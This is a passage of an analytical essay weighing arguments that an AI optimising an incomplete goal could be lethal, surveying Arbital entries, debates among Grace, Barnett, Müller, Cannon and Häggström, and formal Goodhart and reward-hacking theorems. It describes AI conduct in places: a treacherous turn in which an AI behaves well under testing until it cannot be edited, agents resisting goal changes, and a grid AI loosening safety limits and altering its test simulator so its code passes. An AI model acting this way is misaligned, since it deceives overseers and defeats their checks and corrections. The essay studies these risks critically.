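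Whether the trick works depends on how the designer measures compression. If the measure ignores running time, a short program that tries every possible seed already counts as excellent compression, and learning the seed saves nothing. If the measure adds a small, logarithmic penalty for running time, learning the seed saves about log₂ *n* bits, or roughly 5 when *n* is 30. But Looks notes that Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with too little computing power to try every seed, and the trick works on those agents.

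Schmidhuber probably did not make quite the mistake this story attributes to him. Arbital reports that he offered compression progress as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. The New Atlantis (2009), in a live report on the talk, describes a theory of curiosity and art but mentions no such proposal. In his paper, Schmidhuber also treats curiosity as an aid to solving problems someone else has set. But he assumes that curiosity can only help, and he openly ignores the possibility that it might "kill the cat".

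The example is sound as a thought experiment whatever he said, but it supports premise 4 less than it seems to. Yudkowsky is human and thought of the encryption plan, and humans thought of every other published example of this kind too. These examples show that one person can miss a plan that another sees, which is a good reason to have many people attack a proposed goal. Concluding that all of them together would still miss something is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one when the AI can search far more plans than they can.

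The encryption device is also harmless by itself. An AI that spent its time decrypting ones and zeros would not do what its designers intended, but it would threaten nobody unless it sought the world's resources to build more devices.

### Why the best plan tends to be extreme

Unforeseen plans tend to be strange in a predictable way. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives that name to the tendency of the highest-scoring plan to lie at an extreme edge of the range of options. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation, which is that maximising one quantity tends to push every quantity the goal leaves unconstrained to an extreme value. In the smile example:

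number of smiles = matter available ÷ matter per smile

An AI whose only goal is to increase the number of smiles can do so by collecting more matter or by using less of it for each smile. A 70-kilogram person supplies one smile. If a one-milligram model of a smiling face also counts, the same mass supplies 70 million.

A maximiser picks whichever kind of smile it can make in the greatest numbers, which is likely to be a tiny one. This problem is different from ambiguity, because an AI that picked at random among all the things people call smiles would usually pick an ordinary one. In a 2016 talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky insists that the maximiser isn't behaving perversely. He also calls the smile story a fable and says he doesn't intend it as the most likely outcome.

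When a goal is pursued to the extreme, the effect on people depends on what the goal leaves out. Arbital observes that the universe with the most paperclips contains no humans, and that optimising for human safety as hard as possible would reduce human freedom to zero. Both outcomes are dreadful, but the second goal requires people to be alive. Edge instantiation therefore supports premise 5, the lethal method, only for goals that don't require living people.

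A designer might try to prevent extreme plans by capping the goal, but an agent with a capped goal can still gain by making success slightly more certain, which is why Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full of water and 0 if it isn't. If building copies of itself to keep pouring would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, an expected-utility maximiser would build them and might flood the room.

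The designer could instead have the AI accept any plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance of success. Flooding the room still qualifies, and the AI might choose it for an irrelevant reason, for instance because part of its software favours plans that take up less disk space. Arbital treats this as the same problem again, but the argument is much weaker here because the AI's goal, unlike the maximiser's, gives it no reason to prefer flooding to other plans that qualify. Nobody can rule out a flood, but the argument doesn't show that one is the likely default.

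### Forbidding plans one at a time

Designers who notice a bad plan can add a penalty for it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. The table uses invented scores to show the penalty's effect.

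| Plan | Original score | After a penalty for giving people heroin | After a penalty for giving people any drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes and help with the garbage | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Giving people heroin | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Giving people cocaine | 88 | 88 | −12 |
| Paying someone else to give people heroin | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The first penalty leaves cocaine as the best plan, and the second leaves hiring an accomplice. A banned plan probably scored well, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, and similar plans are likely to score well for the same reason. In Arbital's story the programmers then ban accomplices, and the AI plans an advertising campaign for heroin. They ban that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage. Eventually it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will and thinks of altering human brains to produce extreme levels of their own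 opiates.

The problem arises only when the AI searches for plans by their results, the domain is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbouring plans (unlike tic-tac-toe), and the designers cannot say exactly what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but its programmers never have to patch the definition of a win, because the rules state it exactly.

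In the story, patching fails because each improvement to the AI adds new plans. If the set of plans were fixed and finite, patching would eventually work, since every penalty removes at least one bad plan. Penalizing broader categories would help if people knew how to define them, but even a word like "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules. And if the designers could define "low-value" precisely enough to forbid everything it covers, they would no longer need to list separate penalties.

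The programmers catch every drug plan before the AI carries it out. They lose only when they can no longer edit the AI, so the bad ending depends on premise 6 (nobody can stop the AI) as well as premise 4. Arbital accepts that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and let them change its goal, but advises against relying on this.

People also survive in this version, since the AI looks after their twitching bodies so that they can go on being happy. This depends on the story's stipulation that the AI must make human brains happy and can't substitute the smallest, least resource-intensive brains that would count. Arbital's *Context disaster* tells a similar story without that restriction, and it ends with every reachable galaxy converted into tiny molecular computers that implement the AI's definition of happiness. In these stories, humanity's survival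 depends on one restriction in the goal that a designer could easily leave out.

A commenter named Paul, writing under the entry on unblocked strategies, doubted that anyone would build such a machine. He thought that maximising a goal minus a few improvised penalties looked "totally doomed", so reasonable researchers would work on other designs. Paul preferred a design in which an AI does what its overseer would approve of. Someone replied with a bet that this design would also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the details. Both regarded lists of prohibitions as hopeless, but they disagreed about premise 2, that the AI optimises its goal hard. Arbital favours listing what an AI may do over listing what it may not.

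### Good behaviour before the bad option exists

Instead of predicting an AI's plans, its designers could watch how it behaves while it is still weak. The risk is a context disaster, in which the AI behaves well during development and badly once it has more options. Let zero be the value, by the designer's standard V, of never running the AI at all. A context disaster occurs when:

V(best plan on U among the early options) > 0

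V(best plan on U among the later options) < 0

The AI's goal U is the same in both lines. An AI whose goal is to produce smiles might at first be able to do so only by doing its work well, so its users are happy and its tests go well. Later it can stretch people's mouths with steel fingers. The early tests were accurate, but they only tested how the AI chose among harmless options. Arbital compares relying on them to drawing balls from one barrel to predict what is in another.

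Danaher objected that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should reveal whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. This answers the steel fingers case fairly well, because testers can put the AI in a simulation, offer it steel fingers and see whether it uses them. But they can only offer it options they have thought of, so the objection weakens premise 4 without refuting it.

Testing works much less well if the AI knows it is under observation. An AI that expects its programmers to edit its goal as soon as it shows an interest in heroin has a reason to behave well until they can't. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky compares it to a deal in which a stranger is supposed to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday but, if he is a con man, could use the deal to steal ten billion. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, because a con man would hand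 them over just as readily as an honest man:

P(good behaviour | con man) ÷ P(good behaviour | honest) ≈ 1

Someone who first put the odds at 9 to 1 that the stranger was honest should still do so after a hundred five-dollar bills. Danaher found this alarming because it seemed to mean that no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky replied that the argument applies to only one kind of evidence, the short-term results of the AI's outward behaviour. A permanent record of the AI's reasoning might still help if it captured the AI's first intention to hide something.

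A likelihood ratio of 1 also means that good behaviour is no evidence of deception, so an observer who had little reason to suspect the AI before the tests has no more reason afterwards. The con-man argument undermines reassurance from good test behaviour, but it gives no estimate of how often AI systems will have something to hide.

Arbital also describes a kind of context disaster in which an AI that thinks harder may start to consider exotic theories where its actions have a tiny chance of affecting an enormous universe. These remote possibilities may come to dominate its decisions, even without new options or deception.

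### Whether a learned goal avoids the problem

The stories about smiles and happiness all begin with a crude goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems trained on large amounts of data would have such crude goals. She also doubts that a small error in values would be disastrous. People disagree about what matters, and would probably still disagree after long reflection, so human values span a range. If an AI's values fell within that range, its rule might be no worse than some other human's.

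Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could produce a future in which the same perfect moment repeats for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look human either, yet machines that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. She admits she once saw a generated face made of neon green goo. But if an AI learned her values as well as machines have learned faces, she thinks it might carry them out better than she does.

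A face generator produces typical examples of what it has learned, but an AI with a learned goal might search for whatever scores highest. Suppose a learned standard rates a million plans correctly except for one terrible plan, which it gives the top score. A system that picks plans at random will choose that one about once in a million tries, but a maximiser will choose it every time. Arbital argues that a big, complicated, learned utility function can still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after the AI becomes more capable. Researchers have since modelled this kind of failure mathematically.

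This reply depends on premise 2, which Grace also challenges. She describes systems that reliably promote some result without searching for new ways to bring it about. Such an AI might help make Walmart profitable by forecasting demand and planning strategy, and never consider using nanotechnology on customers' brains. If hard maximisation tends to cause nasty surprises, she expects buyers to prefer something milder, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that buyers might still choose more maximisation than is good for everyone else, because others would bear some of the harm.

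Her point about small errors is strong for extinction in particular. Values close to ordinary human values would nearly always include a preference for people being alive, and an AI could be wrong about the relative importance of joy and satisfaction without wanting to remove everyone who feels them. But she concedes in a footnote that the tolerable error might be zero along some dimensions. She also accepts that a trained AI might only pretend to share its designers' values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Premise 1 therefore needs a goal that is wrong in a way that matters for human survival, or that becomes so when an AI optimises it to the limit.

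Matthew Barnett raised a related objection in 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. By then, language models such as GPT-4 could judge outcomes about as sensibly as most people. If asked whether paralysing everyone's face into a grin would make them happy, such a model would answer no. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was proving easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected.

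The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without pursuing it. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments without this affecting its choices.

That doesn't fully answer Barnett, who didn't claim that the models cared. He was writing about how to specify the goal, and designers could in principle use a model's verdicts for that. If a model scored an AI's plans this way, the AI would get no credit for paralysed faces. But the AI would be searching for plans that the model rates highly, and if it searched hard enough it might find one that the model rated wrongly. The dispute with Barnett is then the same as the one with Grace, about how reliable a learned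 standard remains when an AI searches for the plan that scores highest on it.

### Whether the AI would reconsider its goal

A chess program never bribes its opponent, because it searches only for moves on the board. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that a machine could threaten humanity only if it could reason beyond its immediate task, and that such a machine could also question the task. The paper compares a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

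Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a real Go program. In their example, believers in the risk expect the program to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing everyone, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that it could have the first kind of thought but not the second. In their view, the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, meaning general intelligence in the claim that AI would escape human control but only planning skill in the orthogonality thesis.

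This is a serious challenge to the schema at the start of this section, because the AI finds plan B by considering options its designers did not. If the same ability led it to question U, the most inventive machines might be the least likely to pursue a stupid goal.

Häggström replies that the machine can have all of these thoughts. A paperclip maximiser can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard it should nearly always keep the goal it has. One exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it came across, but offered a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for a change of goal. The maximiser would then agree to care about ecosystems, because that would result in more paperclips.

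Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: an objectively correct morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to obey it. Someone who gave each claim an even chance, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but he admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible and the three claims together imply that many of them aren't.

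Even a machine that obeyed the correct morality might not spare humanity. If that morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine might replace people with matter arranged to feel more of it. Müller and Cannon also allow that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was for the best, though they don't hold this view themselves and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

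Häggström shows that a machine could plan broadly and keep a terrible goal without contradiction, but not that training tends to produce machines with a single fixed goal to protect. He doubts that even humans have one. An AI that came out of training with a more human mix of motives might well revise them, though not necessarily for the better.

The two sides disagree less on the practical question than their arguments suggest. Müller and Cannon think highly capable AI could do very significant damage without being superintelligent, and they consider existential risk worth investigating because they might be wrong. Häggström, who defends the argument against them, puts the probability of an AI-related existential catastrophe within 100 years at around 10 percent.

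## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete goal

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Whether an AI could learn a good enough goal, as Grace and Barnett hope, depends on how badly this law would affect that goal. The law doesn't specify how much harm to expect, or when. Recent mathematical models give exact answers to both questions, but the answers depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

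### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that people value. A state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute because having more of anything uses resources. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

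The designers give a robot a goal that names J of the L attributes, where J is less than L. The goal's score rises with each named attribute and does not depend on the others. The robot changes the world bit by bit so that the score approaches its maximum, or grows without limit if it has none. The model specifies nothing else about the robot's behaviour.

Theorem 1 concerns where this ends. If the world settles into a final state s*, then:

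s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the goal doesn't name

To prove this, suppose an unnamed attribute were still above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. That would raise the score, so that state couldn't have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Measuring diversity is costly and measuring well-being is extremely hard, so the goal includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one path the system could take from an invented starting point.

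| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until all four attributes reach 5, the robot does what its designers hoped for. After that, every gain in its score makes people worse off. The loss per point gained is greatest at the end, where raising the score from 14 to 14.1 lowers people's utility by almost 2 points.

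Still, a fall from 16 to 14.1 is not a catastrophe. If the system had started at (1, 1, 3, 3), with most of its resources unused, the robot would have raised utility from 8 to 14.1. The loss is small because diversity and well-being stop at zero. They have to stop there in this example because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

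Unlimited loss requires attributes that can fall without limit, and a robot that always gains a little by lowering them. Suppose the constraint were instead:

2^s₁ + 2^s₂ + 2^s₃ + 2^s₄ ≤ 64

If the unnamed attributes can't go below 0, the robot's final score and people's utility are both 9.91. If they can fall to −10, the score is almost exactly 10 and utility is about −10. If they can fall to −100, utility is about −190, and the robot's score is less than 0.0001 higher than in the −10 case.

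Theorem 2 gives the general condition. These two statements are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every number u, every incomplete goal and every unnamed attribute k, there is a number B such that if bₖ < B, optimisation ends with utility no higher than u.

"Compact" means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns can produce this, because getting more of one thing requires giving up ever more of another, until the exchange isn't worth it. The second statement guarantees any chosen level of misery, provided the floor is then set low enough. When the floor is already set, as in the content example, the damage may be modest.

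Theorem 1 is more relevant to extinction than the unlimited losses of Theorem 2, because the number of living people can't fall below zero. If the goal doesn't mention people, keeping them alive uses resources that the robot could spend on its goal, and the robot continues until it can't raise its score any further, nobody will be left. This is a valid argument for premise 5 (the AI's method is lethal), and it requires no malice or exotic technology.

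Its assumptions are easier to doubt than its logic. An AI that counts human smiles can't gain by removing the people who smile, so its goal in effect includes them. The last steps of optimisation also add very little to the score. In the table, a robot that stopped at 99 percent of its maximum score would leave diversity and well-being at about 1 instead of 0. If the attribute were the human population, stopping there would still be terrible, but it would avoid extinction.

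*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a weaker result from much weaker assumptions. It assumes only that an AI's work has several kinds of quality, that its evaluators measure some of them, and that the AI divides a limited amount of effort in response to the evaluation. It adapts Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers neglect the tasks their employers can't measure. The paper proves that an AI will likewise put too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, and that the total value of its work will fall short of the best possible.

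They expect the problem to grow as AI systems get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and interactions between pairs of tools add more. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 qualities and 100 tools have at least 5,050. Evaluators who could check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91 percent of them with 10 tools and at most 10 percent with 100.

Wang and Huang prove that some shortfall from perfection is inevitable. This supports the strongest version of the extinction argument less than their description of reward hacking as a "structural inevitability" suggests. In their model, the worst an AI can do to any quality is spend no effort on it, which leaves that quality at zero, so the model doesn't cover active destruction.

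### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people could avoid the losses. They let the human look at the world at regular intervals and then keep the robot's goal, replace it or switch the robot off. The best choice depends on what they call an attribute's sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on it. In the content example it equals 1 ÷ (2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers named the right attributes. When all four reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and any further trade does harm. The goal therefore worked well until then, although it ended badly, and designers who switched the robot off at that point would have kept a utility of 20.

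Theorem 3 generalises this. If the goal includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, every small enough improvement in the score also improves people's utility. The human can then choose new attributes and repeat the process until the top J + 1 sensitivities are equal. This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning it never lowers an attribute outside the goal without getting the full benefit for the goal. A wasteful robot might severely reduce well-being for a negligible gain in revenue. With the worst possible robot, only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss.

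If the robot can also hold every unnamed attribute steady, people can do better still. At each step, they name the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the world converges on the best possible state. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), they could name revenue and diversity, which would both end up at 5, and then engagement and well-being, which would also end up at 5. Utility would rise from 16 to 18 to 20, even though the robot's goal would be incomplete at every step.

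These results contradict the claim that an incomplete goal must lead to disaster, but they hold only under demanding conditions. People have to know what matters most to them at each moment, the robot has to change the world slowly compared with how fast they react, and it must not stop them from changing its goal. A superintelligence might well violate the last two conditions, which would amount to premise 6 (nobody can stop the AI).

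### Goals that mention everything but contain errors

In a 2026 review, Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that ignore some attributes completely. A goal could instead depend on everything people value, but in a simpler way than their real values do. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extended the model to such goals and found a condition under which some of them are still catastrophic. They call a goal catastrophic if the true value of the world falls to the lowest available level as the AI's optimising power grows without limit.

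Their simplest model starts with a list of possible states and an AI whose designers have checked that it misjudges at most a fraction β of them. In their example the AI controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two ways of diverting one train, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. An AI that agrees with people about everything except the crash, which it rates at 1, will crash the trains. Theorem 4.1 covers any number of states, |X|, provided that people don't value every state equally and that they give no state a perfect 1:

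a catastrophic goal can pass the check if and only if β ≥ 1 ÷ |X|

If people rate no state as perfect, one error is enough for the AI to rate a disaster above every other state. If they do rate some states as perfect, a disaster can at best tie with those states unless the AI also underrates them. When 100,000 of a million states are perfect, for example, the AI has to make 100,001 errors, underrating every perfect state and overrating one disaster. For a world that varies continuously, Cross and colleagues find that no check of this kind is strict enough to exclude every catastrophic goal.

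These theorems show that a catastrophic goal could pass the check, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. If the railway AI misjudged one state at random and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the crash would get the highest score only 2.5 percent of the time (1/4 × 1/10). Larger worlds are more worrying. Suppose an AI gives random scores to 1,000 of a million states, chosen at random, and no correct score is above 0.9. The top score will then almost certainly belong to one of the errors, so the AI will in effect choose a state at random. How bad that would be depends on how much a random possible state is worth.

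An older theorem has the same limitation. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved it in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it along with a correction to a companion result. A goal is hackable if some change in behaviour raises its score while lowering the true reward. When an AI has a large enough range of possible behaviours, every goal is hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward or gives every behaviour the same score. If the list of possible behaviours is finite, other unhackable goals exist, except in some special cases. But a goal counts as hackable even if only one change in behaviour has this effect and the loss of true reward is tiny.

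The size of an error in the reward is also a poor guide to the damage it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a final goal worth M points but must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If the designers mistakenly give it M/20 points per time step for staying at an intermediate state, which is only a means to the goal, it will stay there forever. With M = 100 and a wait of 1,000 time steps, reaching the goal earns only about 0.1 points per time step, while staying put earns 5. This is a constructed example, and its relevance to real systems depends on how often their rewards confuse means with ends.

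### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to turning the whole argument for accidental extinction into a theorem. It considers goals that depend only on outcomes, not on how the AI brings them about, and defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance.

An uninformed policy is behaviour that reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the best average result of such a policy the contemporary value, V₀, because the policy leaves the world roughly as it is.

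An uninformed reward is a goal unrelated to what people want, such as a random formula for scoring camera images. A superintelligent robot that pursued it would rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, and people would probably find the result dreadful. The best average result of optimising an uninformed reward is the primordial value, V̄. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, and far below V₀. A catastrophe is any average result below a threshold, V†, that lies between them:

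V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results of optimising the best uninformed reward. In this model, an incompetent agent is therefore safe, and the danger comes from an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

Their main theorem concerns the information that a goal has to contain. If an AI that perfectly maximises its goal r̂ is to stay above the threshold, then:

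I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that r̂ carries about the true goal r*. To find p, take the chance that a fully informed AI could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, average this over the worlds it might be in, and use the outcome for which the average is highest. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

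Dividing by p matters because the designer has to write the goal without knowing which outcomes are attainable. Suppose only one outcome in 1,000 is. The AI knows which ones are attainable, and it will pick the one with the highest score. Ranking a single safe outcome first won't help if that outcome is impossible. The goal has to rank a safe outcome highest among the attainable ones in each of about 1,000 different situations.

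With invented values of V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is 1 in 1,000, a safe goal needs at least 2,300 bits, which is less than a page of text. If p is 1 in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement would be far larger. Their example is an AI that writes and maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome is a complete record of everything that happens to the software from now on, and they suggest that describing just one might take terabytes. The goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, and no designer could supply that many terabytes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to single out some safe outcome, and describing one completely could take many more. The two numbers are close only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. They may be, if nearly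 all possible records are gibberish, but the paper doesn't estimate how rare they are.

The grid example also shows how such a goal might fail. The AI's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers could patch the reward once they had noticed this. They write that "No single bad outcome is inevitable", but they think there are too many possible failures to exclude them all beforehand, which is a quantitative version of premise 4 (nobody can list the harms).

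The number depends on two strong conditions. What people want must be independent of what is attainable, and the value of each outcome must be independent of the value of every other. Under the second condition, an AI that learned that people dislike a particular blackout would learn nothing about whether they dislike one that lasts a minute longer. Real AI systems do generalise, if imperfectly, and Marklund and colleagues describe the second condition as a limitation.

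They therefore prove another version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have equal value, and the groups' values are independent. The same formula applies, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable group. They argue that p could still be tiny if similar outcomes are always attainable or unattainable together.

This is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. For the group of all outcomes in which humanity survives, p would be close to 1, because a superintelligence could surely reach one of them in almost any world. The minimum would then shrink to a few bits. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think survival is as hard to specify as everything else people want, though a low minimum doesn't prove that it is easy.

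The result also concerns an average over possible true goals and possible worlds. If a goal contains too little information, the average outcome falls below the threshold, but particular cases may still turn out well.

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an AI that starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts towards higher-scoring ones, rather than simply maximising its score. The size of the shift depends on a number λ, the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the AI gets the contemporary value, V₀. The paper proves that, provided that these policies sometimes differ in their true value, for any limit on the information in the goal, however small, some goal within that limit and some λ above zero give a better result than V₀.

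Mild optimisation can help because even a very noisy goal can point slightly in the right direction. If the score is a small contribution from the true value plus random noise, shifting a little towards high scores helps on average, while shifting all the way mostly selects noise. The theorem guarantees only some improvement, perhaps a tiny one, and only for a suitably chosen goal. It doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe, but it shows that a goal far too crude for a perfect maximiser can be useful to a weaker AI.

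### Rare but enormous errors

Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. People compare the model's answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original, trusted model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when developers can rely on this penalty.

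Let V be the true quality of an answer, X the reward model's error and U = V + X the score. Training looks for the policy π that maximises:

E[U] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the trusted policy and β is the strength of the penalty. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two policies behave and is zero if they are identical.

The answer depends on how common very large errors are. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of one larger than x eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a bell curve. They are heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the trusted policy's answers are heavy-tailed, a policy can have both an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence.

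Such a policy nearly always behaves like the trusted one, but occasionally gives an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. If it has a 10 in t chance of giving an answer with an error above t, its average error rises by at least about 10, whatever t is. The table shows the approximate divergence, in natural units of information, for two invented error distributions.

| Error threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Divergence if P(error > x) = 1/x³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if P(error > x) = e⁻ˣ (light tail) |
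|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the errors have a light tail, the policy always incurs about the same penalty for the extra score, but when they have a heavy tail, it can reduce the penalty to almost nothing by favouring rarer and more extreme errors.

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that the score goes to infinity while the average true quality ends up no higher than the trusted model's. For a chatbot, this would only waste the training. It would be much more serious for an AI capable of lethal acts, since even one in 100,000 might be disastrous. The theorem shows that this penalty might hardly discourage an overrated act, but not that the act would be lethal.

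If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and the true quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of the best policy instead grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty. In this case, optimising the wrong goal harder gives people more of what they want.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that this can hold even when error and quality are related. If the true goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold keeps rising as the threshold rises. For example, if the two are uncorrelated and the goal's variance is twice the error's, options scoring above 30 have an average true value of about 20. The score becomes almost useless for ranking the highest-scoring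 options, but pursuing it still helps. They call this benign Goodhart.

They also give an example of the reverse, in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. The average true value starts at 1 and approaches zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. In this example a lighter tail eventually makes the fall faster, so rare large errors aren't the only danger. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the average true value falls towards minus infinity. As with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's attributes, this can happen only if the true value has no lower bound.

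Kwa and colleagues give a simple example in which a relationship between error and quality causes trouble even with light tails. True quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers accurately if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but erratically if it is in between. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers that it has overrated. Kwa and colleagues say that average true quality approaches 0 as the score rises, although the arithmetic seems to give 1. Either way, raising the score further soon stops improving true quality.

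To see which situation developers face, they tested two open-source reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. Using the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13.

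This is mildly reassuring about those two reward models, but there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the search could easily have missed an enormous error. Other researchers have found that true quality falls when small reward models are heavily optimised. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality wouldn't cause this, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably related to quality. Their theorem shows only that a policy with rare, extreme errors exists, and they doubt that ordinary training would usually find it. Capping the reward would rule out such a policy, though it could distort the goal in other ways. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid losses beyond the cap.

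### Assumptions the models share

The theorems that predict disaster all assume that the goal stays fixed while the AI optimises it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends dropping this assumption. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a formula, so developers might train a car to imitate human drivers instead. The paper proposes working on AI that generalises across all the requirements such a substitute was meant to represent, rather than fitting the substitute more closely. It also warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the substitute and those requirements. The theorems would not apply to a system that generalised well enough, but the paper does not prove that anyone can build one.

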